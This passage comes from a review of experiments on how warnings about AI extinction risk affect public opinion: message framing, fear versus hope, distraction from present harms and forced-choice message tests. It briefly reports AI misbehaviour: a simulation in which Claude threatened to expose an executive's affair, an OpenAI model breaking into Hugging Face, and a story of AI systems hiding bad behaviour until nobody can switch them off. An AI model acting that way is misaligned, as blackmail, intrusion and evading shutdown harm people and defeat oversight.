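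The counterarguments were short and often good. Against the claim that a more intelligent species always dominates, AI Impacts noted that elephants are much cleverer than beetles but haven't obviously dominated them. Against the argument about competent agents, it noted that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which haven't wiped anyone out. Readers who lower their estimates after seeing these counterarguments aren't necessarily making a mistake. The finding is still a problem for campaigners, because people outside an experiment usually hear both sides. Anyone who reads about Coxon's resignation, for example, is likely to come across Huang's reply.

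A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had the opposite result. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience for their estimates before and after Nate Soares spoke about his book. Soares gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of the 89 people whose before and after answers the researchers could match, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them.

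Soares could answer objections, whereas on the AI Impacts page the objection came last and nobody replied to it. The commenter who explained the expert result also suggested following each counterargument with a response, and thought this might cancel the effect of merely seeing that an objection exists.

But there are other differences. The audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate was already around 50% before the talk. For this estimate, they were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and if doubters were more likely to leave early, the matched group leaned towards people who liked the talk. There was no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the paper's two writers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may also have felt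 pressure to report a higher number after a talk arguing for one, although their answers were anonymous.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Two people are too few to support a conclusion, but it would make sense if objections had more effect on people who already knew the argument than on those hearing it for the first time.

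A simple experiment could separate the explanations. One group would get an argument, another the argument and an objection, and a third the argument, the objection and a reply. If the reply restores the argument's original effect, campaigners should raise objections themselves and answer them. If it doesn't, a message that works on people who have heard no objections may soon lose its effect in public, where people are likely to hear them.

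### Explaining the mechanism or telling a story

The closest thing to a test of the indifference framing is a pilot study by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. His friends and family often asked why a machine, which has no desires, would become malicious. In conversation, he found it effective to explain that an AI takes its goals literally and then give the indifference argument, the standard answer to people who bring up *Terminator*.

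He then tested it on 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives and 80 recruited through Prolific. Each read one of four short texts, with 25 readers per text. One listed experts who were worried. Another gave the explanation about literal goals. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell an honest candidate from a schemer. The last was a story in which companies keep training bad behaviour out of their AI systems, the systems learn to avoid getting caught instead, and competition keeps everyone pressing ahead until nobody can switch the systems off.

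The explanation about literal goals increased concern the least, with an average score of 1.24, and the story increased it the most, with 1.88. The story also increased support for federal regulation the most, with a score of 2.04 compared with 1.60.

These gaps could easily be due to chance. Wilson used a standard test statistic, F, which compares the differences between groups with the differences among people in the same group. If all four texts worked equally well, F would be about 1. It was 1.67 for concern, and texts with identical effects would produce a value at least that high about 18% of the time. For regulation it was 0.99, about the value expected if the texts worked equally well. If the real differences were as large as the ones he measured, he would have needed about 55 readers per text to have a good chance of detecting them.

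Wilson also measured change by asking people how the reading had affected their concern. That question encourages them to say it had, and 79% did. The study had no control text, so we don't know how many would have said the same after reading about an unrelated topic, such as music.

Still, the explanation that worked in conversation came last in the written study. In conversation, Wilson gave it to people who had just asked the question it answers, but in the study he gave it to everyone. Few of the doubters in the Rethink Priorities study raised that question, so the explanation would answer something most of them hadn't asked. The indifference framing could therefore be the best reply to one objection but a poor opening argument.

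The texts also differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered. The story mentions competition, develops over several years and has characters of a sort, while the explanation defines "rational agent" and "general intelligence". Both state that the AI isn't acting from malice. The explanation even includes a real example that resembles a film villain, a Microsoft chatbot that told a philosophy professor it could blackmail and ruin him.

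An older study, which used real journalism, has the same difficulty. In April 2023, researchers showed 350 Americans one of seven news articles or videos about extinction from AI, with 50 people seeing each. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, more than any other item. Another *TIME* article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4. Trust in the magazine can't explain the difference, but the writers' fame might.

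However, when people rated their concern from 0 to 10, both articles raised the average by 1.3 points, so Yudkowsky's looks more persuasive only on the probability measure. With 50 readers per article, a few people who jump from 5% to 90% can raise the average probability a lot without much effect on the average concern rating. The observatory works to raise awareness of extinction risk, and its experiment had no control group that read something unrelated.

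### Describing AI in human terms

People who advise against *Terminator* language usually worry about anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities to things that aren't human. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) called anthropomorphic bias a recurring theme in writing on AI safety and concluded that the risks of AI "arise from indifference, not malevolence". Many people have drawn the lesson that describing AI as if it had a mind makes the danger sound like fiction. Critics of AI companies also want to avoid such language, but because they think it makes the software sound more powerful than it is.

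Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. Between January and May 2026, Americans without a computing background read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Half of each group read a version that described the software in human terms, and the other half read a version that didn't. Where one version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The researchers changed verbs that suggest a human mind and sentences that make the AI the actor, so "AI is crafting content" became "AI is being used to produce content". A further group read unedited articles about catastrophe. After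 excluding people who did badly on a reading test, the researchers had 815 participants.

Everyone answered questions before and after reading. The table shows how the average answer changed, in points on a five-point scale.

| Articles | People | Positive view of AI's effect on society | Confidence in safety testing | Agreement that people may lose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human terms | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
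| Language models, plain terms | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human terms | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain terms | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Catastrophe | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

Human terms made very little difference. The researchers measured this with Bayes factors, which give how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. When they combined both technologies, 12 of their 13 measures favoured the hypothesis that wording had no effect, and the other was inconclusive. For loss of control, the results were about seven times more likely if wording made no difference than if it made a modest one. The evidence was weaker for language models alone, where only seven of the 13 measures clearly favoured no effect. The researchers note that small effects could build up over years of reading, and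 a single session of about 40 minutes can't detect that.

The articles about catastrophe did worsen readers' opinion of AI's effect on society and lower their confidence that testing could make AI safe. The Bayes factor for the change in opinion about society was more than 100,000. People who read neutral articles moved slightly the other way on both questions, so the effect isn't just a result of answering twice.

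The researchers called the result for loss of control inconclusive because they compared each reader's answers only with that reader's earlier ones, and the questions had changed in between. Before reading, people rated mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and afterwards they rated stronger ones, such as that people may no longer be able to turn AI off. Agreement fell in every group because the later statements were stronger, but it fell least among those who had read about catastrophe. Since the researchers assigned the articles at random, the neutral groups show roughly how far the harder questions lowered the scores. The catastrophe articles left people 0.15 to 0.27 points more worried about losing control than the articles on language models did, and 0.55 to 0.61 points more than those on recommendation systems. This suggests an effect that the researchers'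 own test did not detect, though a modest one in the comparison with articles on language models.

There is no way to tell which part of the catastrophe articles caused the effect. The excerpts came from a paper by the Center for AI Safety on several kinds of catastrophe, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. Together they contain misspecification, expert opinion and something that looks very much like malice. The researchers also reported strong evidence that these readers began to describe a chatbot in more human terms, but the Bayes factor was 2.67, below the threshold of 3 they had set for moderate evidence.

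The experiment suggests that campaigners can write naturally. They are unlikely to lose anything by writing "the AI decides" instead of "the system is used to produce a decision". The experiment doesn't show that they can safely write "the AI hates us", because none of the neutral articles gave the software a hostile motive, which would make it a villain in a way that the ability to think does not.

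Telling people that AI isn't conscious may not be necessary either. In a pilot for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a study of how to talk about bias in AI, 250 people each read one of five definitions of AI. Two did the most to reduce the idea that AI is sentient. One said that AI finds patterns in large amounts of data but has no awareness or consciousness as humans do. The other said only that AI is a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data. The plain description seems to have worked without the denial, although with about 50 readers for each definition the pilot couldn't have detected a small advantage from including it.

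### Admitting that it sounds like a film

Some campaigners do the opposite of the usual advice. After their first script failed with conservatives, the Engagious researchers wrote another for new groups in August. They replaced the three executives with a simple account of the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. They also acknowledged that the risk sounded like science fiction and Hollywood.

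Participants responded by naming films and programmes, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious still reported a sizeable persuasive effect, although the usual theory predicts that a warning fails when it reminds people of science fiction. People now found plausible what they had treated as conjecture in July. Most hadn't heard of the incident before, and many were horrified.

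This fits the research on availability, but Engagious gives no sample sizes, and it changed several things at once. The August script dropped the executives, added the incident, admitted the resemblance to films and replaced the claim that AI makes people stupid with the claim that it dehumanises them. Any of these changes could have helped. The two sets of groups also met weeks apart, while news of the incident was still coming out. The result shows that reminding people of *Terminator* doesn't always ruin a warning, but not that the reminder helped.

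Participants in the July study supported all six policies in the script, including a compulsory "kill switch" and a duty to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This makes the question less urgent for anyone who mainly wants new laws.

These results, together with Carpenter and Young's finding that the "killer robots" label didn't reduce opposition to autonomous weapons, give little support to the belief that film-like language drives audiences away. They don't show that warnings should feature a malicious AI. The better reason to leave malice out is still that hatred is a weak explanation for why an AI would harm people. A careful listener would be right to reject a warning that depends on it, even if less careful listeners are persuaded.

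### A trial that would settle the question

No published trial seems to have compared malice with indifference while holding everything else constant. The design isn't difficult. Every participant would read about the same disaster. In 2040, say, an AI system that runs a country's power grid cuts off the electricity, and most of the population dies. Only the sentence that explains why would change:

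- **Malice:** the system had come to hate the people who could switch it off.
- **Indifference:** it needed the electricity for a calculation, and the people using it had no bearing on the result.
- **Misspecification:** its makers had told it to minimise complaints about power cuts, and the dead don't complain.

A race between companies can go with any of the three motives, so competition doesn't belong on this list. Instead, half the readers of each version should learn that the company skipped a safety test because a rival was about to launch, and the other half that it carried out every test it had planned. These six texts would show, with one set of people, which motive is most believable and whether a race makes any of them more believable.

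Two more groups are necessary. One would read nothing, as in the FrameWorks Institute's three main experiments, which had 7,867 participants in total. Comparing the other groups with this one would reveal any backfire. The second would read something dull about AI and power grids, for the same reason that AI Impacts included music.

Participants should give their estimates only once, after reading. Asking twice encourages people to be consistent, and random assignment makes the groups comparable without a first estimate. Researchers could then compare the share of each group that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. The median in the AI Impacts poll was 11%, so that share would probably be near half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, such as 50% against 55%, they would need about 1,560 people for each motive and for each of the two extra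 groups, or 7,800 altogether. That is roughly the size of the FrameWorks experiments. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 people, and at that rate the sample would cost about $12,000.

The questions should include whether the scenario sounds like science fiction and whether the writer seems trustworthy, since a text could raise p(doom) while damaging the writer's credibility. People who doubt the scenario should explain why in their own words, as Rethink Priorities' participants did. A random half of the readers should also see a short rebuttal after the text, because an argument's advantage would be of little use outside the experiment if it disappeared when somebody objected.

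Several writers should each produce a full set of the texts, because a well-written sentence about hatred could beat a clumsy one about indifference. The trial should count a motive as better only if it wins in most of the sets. The researchers should also publish their main comparison before they collect data. With three motives, a race, a rebuttal and several questions, someone searching the results afterwards would almost certainly find a winner.

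## Experiments on fear, hope and talk of extinction

Researchers have compared frightening warnings about AI with more hopeful ones, but they have not yet compared warnings about AIs that hate people with warnings about AIs that are indifferent to them. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI seemed to be advancing fast and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

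Participants then rated the existential risk from AI on a scale of 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised ratings the most and the hope article the least. Among readers of the fear article, 9% chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were the same size, that is about 27 people compared with six. Readers of the fear article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1.

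The fear article also did the most to raise support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and all three articles raised support for this. The hope article raised it the most, though the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Its advantage didn't seem to come from hopeful feelings, but its readers were more likely to believe that regulation would work and found the article more credible. Fear was still associated with more support for regulation.

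People can want a pause just because the danger seems great, but to want a regulator they also have to think it would achieve something. Some liberals in the Engagious focus groups liked specific rules but expected companies to flout them or the government to enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Making the danger more vivid wouldn't resolve these doubts about enforcement.

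### How an article can frighten readers and lose credibility

The fear article raised ratings the most, although readers found it less credible. This can happen when fear raises ratings more than doubt lowers them. Suppose fear raises the average rating by 0.9 points and some readers' suspicion of exaggeration lowers it by 0.3. The rating still rises by 0.6, but an equally frightening article that people believed would have raised it by 0.9.

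An article that covers only risks invites suspicion because it leaves out things a fair-minded writer would probably mention, such as efforts to reduce those risks. A single reader may feel both alarmed and suspicious, or the article may alarm some readers and put others off. Average responses can't show which is happening. This matters to campaigners because in the second case they could send the frightening version to the readers it alarms and a calmer one to those it puts off.

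This explanation is less certain than the ranking of the articles. Roniger assigned the articles at random, but she measured fear and credibility only afterwards. Someone who already believed in the danger might have felt more afraid and found the article more credible without either reaction changing their rating. She also wrote just one article for each tone, so some other difference between the three could have affected the results. She says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and describes her choice of statistical tests as a bit of a mess.

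Hopeful claims about AI can be hard to believe too. Engagious also played its groups an optimistic script, written as the opposing side's case, with claims of rapid gains in health, food production and the economy. Listeners didn't believe many of them.

The effect of hope also depends on what the hope is about. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic and lowered their support for regulation. Roniger's hope article raised support, probably because the hope was about precautions. Readers who expect the technology to turn out well have less reason to want rules than readers who expect rules to work.

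### Whether extinction headlines distract from present harms

Many critics object more to the attention that warnings about extinction take up than to their tone. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks instead. If such warnings distract people, reading about extinction should make them care less about problems like biased software and lost jobs.

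Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups.

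In Study 1, people rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how much it would matter. They therefore asked about likelihood and impact separately in Study 2, and asked all three questions in Study 3. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
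|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
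| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A rise of 0.28 is the same as 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not changing. The effect is modest, but it came from five headlines and appeared again four months later with different people.

The only sign of distraction is the −0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for three or four to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. They therefore applied a stricter standard, which this result narrowly missed. Three results met it: the two increases in the first row and the 0.18 rise in concern about immediate harm, which is the opposite of what distraction would produce.

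Study 3 found no fall in the impact rating. Calculations from its published figures indicate that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale would be hard to reconcile with the data. But the study included no Britons, so it couldn't have detected a distraction effect limited to Britain. Its participants also rated every statement, while those in Study 2 rated only one of each kind.

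Even people who had just read about catastrophe thought immediate harms were more likely. Hoes announced the result by saying that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, objected strongly to the phrase but accepted the finding, and pointed out that any bias she had would have worked against that result. Her use of the dismissive label is odd, because people who worry about extinction often cite her experiments in their defence.

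### What headline experiments leave untested

People in these experiments could rate every harm as serious, because a high score for one didn't limit the scores they could give the others. A parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose which harms to discuss, and the distraction argument is partly about that kind of choice. Reading five headlines once is also not much like seeing years of news coverage. Hoes seems to recognise these limits. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

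*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the experiments provide evidence against a simple effect on individuals but little evidence about how institutions set their agendas, whom they fund, which experts they consult and what regulators focus on. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms harder to see.

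*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument about institutions into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment and makes technology executives more prominent, which then draws attention away from current harms. The paper questions the causal claim at each step. For example, ChatGPT may have led to the investment, which may then have led to the alarm. Even if alarm did increase investment, current harms wouldn't necessarily get less attention. But the paper accepts that executives could distract from those harms by resisting regulation and promising to regulate themselves.

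Events in 2023, when warnings about extinction first became prominent, give mixed evidence on whether such warnings draw institutions away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to catastrophe and one was on democracy, rights and fairness. The government had chosen that emphasis, arguing that other international bodies were better placed to handle the rest. In August, the Ford Foundation, which finances work on present harms, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, much more than its earlier grants to the group. However, foundations often take months to decide on grants, so that one may have been under way before the warnings became prominent. The question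 remains open because nobody can know what these institutions would have done without the warnings.

### Earlier before-and-after studies

The Existential Risk Observatory ran the earliest experiments on extinction warnings about AI, beginning in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared. It showed each of 500 American and Dutch participants one of ten articles or videos, with 50 people per item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles did.

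Neither this study nor the observatory's later one had a control group, so the articles and videos may not account for the whole rise. The other main measure in both studies is weaker still. The observatory asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction, and counted awareness as higher if AI appeared or moved up the list after the article or video. By that measure, awareness rose in 40% of people. But someone who has just watched a video about AI killing everyone is likely to think of AI whether or not the video was convincing. A reader also warned that members of the site the observatory recruited from are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden.

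The second study, in April 2023, suggested that the outlet affects how much a story raises awareness. Awareness rose in 52% of those who read an article from *The Economist* but in only about 30% of those who saw Fox News items. More than 80% of the *Economist* readers trusted the outlet to some extent, compared with 55% to 62% of the Fox News groups. But the outlets had published different stories, so we can't tell how much of the gap in awareness came from trust. Testing that would require showing everyone the same article and changing only the outlet's name.

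The observatory has repeated the list question since then, and the answers people give before reading anything are more useful than its experiments. AI appeared in 7% of lists in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. In 2026 the figure reached 34%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The title overstates the result, because 300 people from a paid survey site don't represent the American public. The observatory itself says that the 34% isn't very meaningful on its own, but it has more confidence in the upward trend. It suggests that faster progress in AI and the incidents of the summer of 2026 caused the latest rise, but the survey question can't separate their effects from those of other news.

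Most of these experiments measured opinion minutes after people had read something. The observatory assumed from earlier research that about half of such an effect persists. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that less may persist. The study followed up with 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after a conversation in which an AI or a human had tried to change their attitudes. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The study tested conversations rather than articles, but there is no obvious reason why the effect of reading five headlines would last longer, so a campaign may have to repeat its message for years.

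### Bringing the danger closer

Warning people that AI would threaten jobs sooner did not make them significantly more alarmed in a March 2024 experiment by Anil Menon and a colleague named Zhang, which UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes. The experiment tested whether a danger feels more real when it is closer. Three groups were told that AI able to threaten jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth was given no date. The near dates did not backfire either. The experiment only covered jobs, and extinction in 2030 might alarm people more than extinction in 2060, but campaigners who rely on short deadlines have no experiment that shows this.

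Another way to bring a danger closer is to put the reader into the story. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system in which people write a story about their own lives under some future policy while an AI suggests the next few words. The stories were about science funding and attacks on satellites rather than AI risk. In one, a participant has to wait 14 months for a specialist's appointment after cuts to medical training. The researchers compared the system with an expert-written story on the same subject and with co-writing a story on an unrelated one, such as meeting a celebrity.

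In both experiments, writing their own story made the risk feel closer to people than the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Compared with unrelated writing, it raised support for policy by 0.67 standard deviations for satellite security but by only 0.10 for science funding, which could be chance. A risk can therefore start to feel personal without much change in what people want done about it. The method is also harder to use for human extinction from AI, because a story in which everyone dies has to stop just when the worst harm begins, while a delayed appointment fits easily into a story about ordinary life.

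### Ways a warning could backfire

Some people might find a warning so extreme that they end up thinking the danger is smaller than they did before. Trippenbach and colleagues expect talk of death to provoke this kind of defensive reaction. The experiments found no such effect on average. Roniger's fear article reduced the share of people who gave the lowest possible rating, and Hoes and Gilardi's existential headlines raised concern about existential harm. The fear article did lose some credibility, which weakened the warning but didn't reverse its effect. At a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kestin and Soares found that the share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17% to 28%, although the audience had chosen to come. These results are averages, so a minority could still have reacted badly.

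The clearest reversal so far came in the first round of the AI Impacts poll, but the counterarguments printed under the warnings probably caused it.

*Fatalism* is harder to detect, because a fatalist accepts the warning. Someone certain that AI will kill everyone has no more reason to write to a senator than someone certain that it won't. In a study that measures only perceived risk, the warning would seem to have worked on this person. Roniger's results count against widespread fatalism, since readers of the fear article wanted a pause more than the control group did and were more inclined to look for information and talk to others about AI risks in the next six months. The effects on these intentions were small, however, and people who intend to have a conversation may never have it.

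There is some evidence of fatalism about jobs. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) describes experiments by Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs. They found that people who see AI as replacing workers regard democracy as less legitimate and engage less in politics. This matters to campaigners who want to talk about jobs instead of extinction, because the safer subject may have drawbacks too. Granulo suggests telling people that democratic choices can shape the future. Nobody seems to have tested whether extinction warnings also reduce political engagement, or whether his remedy would work for them.

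A warning can also reduce trust in the person who gives it. Engagious's July script failed with conservatives, which suggests that an audience's existing distrust can defeat a message, but not that the message created any. Testing that would require comparing trust in the speaker between people who had heard the warning and people who had not, which none of these studies did. Forecasts that miss their dates may damage trust more. Sacks and Huang already cite failed predictions against people who warn about AI, but whether the wider public trusts those people less as a result is conjecture.

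The last worry is that some people who hear that superintelligence would give its owner control of the world will want it for themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory (2022) acknowledges this problem, known in the field as an information hazard, but thinks it can do more good than harm by communicating responsibly. Its first study found that people who had become more aware of the risk were no more likely to support military involvement in developing AI. That is mildly reassuring about voters, but no experiment has covered the ministers, generals and company founders who might copy a rival.

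Researchers have observed politicians citing the AI race as a reason to speed up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American policymakers use competition with China to justify light regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. Campaigners who describe the same race conclude that everyone needs to slow down together. The claim that their warnings gave politicians the idea is conjecture, since governments compete over profitable technologies without prompting from campaigners.

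Still, someone hearing about the race for the first time could draw either conclusion. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that if the United States restrained itself, nothing would restrain China. Most of them supported a binding international agreement.

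## Forced-choice message tests

People in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could rate every harm from AI as serious, but a campaigner with room for only one warning has to choose. Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, is a market research method that tests such choices by having people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling items from small sets. In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations used MaxDiff to compare warnings about AI, and existential risk came last.

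### How MaxDiff works

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They surveyed 1,063 Americans through online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

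That makes 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each message. The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown.

If a message appeared 3,500 times, and people picked it as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 600 times, it would score (1,200 − 600) / 3,500, or about +0.17. If people chose at random, it would score about zero, because they would pick it as most and least compelling about equally often. Many analysts instead fit a statistical model that accounts for which other messages each one appeared with, but when the sets are random, the model usually ranks the messages in much the same order.

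Researchers like the method because people can't give every message a high score, as they often do on rating scales. It is also precise: with 3,540 showings per message, the margin of error on a score near zero is about 0.02 either way, or somewhat more because each person answered 15 times. The margin is much wider for small groups. If about 120 respondents were aged 18 to 24, they saw each message only 400 times in total, and their margin would be about 0.07.

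### Results by theme and group

| Theme | Overall result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Picked more often as least compelling | Ages 25 to 34 |
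| Mental health | Low, mostly because of one message | Ages 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | Ages 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

The abstract describes existential risk as the worst theme across all demographics, which overstates the result. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but the youngest adults put it ahead of two other themes.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to people's reluctance to think about death. But messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill many people, beat messages about inequality and mental health. Familiarity is a better explanation, since almost everyone has heard of nuclear weapons.

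Three messages are also a small sample for a whole theme. One mental health message said AI was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. It scored very badly, and without it the theme's average would have risen to about zero.

The researchers compared themes and, within each theme, tactics such as stressing a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story. They didn't compare explanations of why an AI would kill people, such as malice, indifference, misspecification and competition, so the result can't show whether a different explanation would have moved existential risk out of last place.

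### What a forced choice can't show

MaxDiff scores are relative. Suppose reading about jobs makes 12 more people in every 100 willing to sign a petition, and reading about extinction makes six more willing. The extinction message would score lower in a MaxDiff test even though it works. If both messages made people less willing to sign, one would still score higher. This test could not distinguish these cases because it had no comparison group that read nothing.

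The result also depends on which competing messages the researchers include. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, makes a related complaint about an AI poll of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026). One question made respondents choose between helping workers even if that limited technology companies' profits and helping the companies even if that eliminated jobs. ITIF objected that this presupposes a conflict between the two. MaxDiff avoids this problem because its options aren't competing policies, but someone who finds all four messages convincing still has to call one of them the least compelling.

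People may find a message compelling without changing their minds, as AI Impacts found with its highly rated message about music. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people act, for example by contacting a representative, but they measured choices on a screen, and people can be wrong about what would move them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment with Extinction Rebellion in which more than 350,000 Facebook users saw advertisements for local climate events. People had said that a polite invitation would work better on them than an urgent demand, but the urgent demand worked better. The Seismic focus groups give a similar reason for caution about messages on jobs. Participants cared deeply about their work but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely connected the problem to politics.

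The researchers also had a reason to want this result, because it supports the strategy they recommend. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* describes the organisation's aim as making responsible AI "a human priority", and it argues against extinction messages before presenting the test. Nothing suggests that the researchers rigged the test, and they take extinction seriously themselves. Still, people who expect a theme to lose may write weaker messages for it without noticing. The test would be fairer if Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the extinction messages.

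### A British trial with a petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a trial that avoids some of these problems. According to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it planned to give randomly chosen groups different harms to read about, then see who would sign a petition or join a campaign. The trial covered 3,467 British adults in March 2026, and *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder, gives the results. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

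The two tests had similar results for extinction but different winners. The jobs theme won in the United States but did only moderately well in Britain, where an environmental theme won. The American test didn't include an environmental theme.

The top-scoring harm scores exactly 100, so the index probably measures the others relative to it. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act, and it doesn't show whether reading about extinction was more or less effective than reading nothing. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines people who read about different harms. The lab's founder had worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and the lab's donors include a climate fund. The researchers registered the trial in advance, which limits how far any climate sympathies could affect the analysis, but not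 how far they could affect the choice of texts.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. As with fear in Roniger's study, the researchers didn't assign the emotion at random, and people who already sign petitions may get angry more easily.

The post also compares two events from early 2026. About 300 people joined a London march that it presents as an extinction protest, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes much less effort than marching. PauseAI UK, which campaigns on extinction, also says it organised the march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms, and that the two groups turned out in equal numbers. The march is therefore weak evidence of how many people extinction can mobilise.

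The post also claims that, according to the Seismic Foundation, public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, citing the foundation's survey among other polls, describe it as steady at around 60%. Campaigners should check the poll questions before relying on either trend.

### Whether everyday worries lead to the right laws

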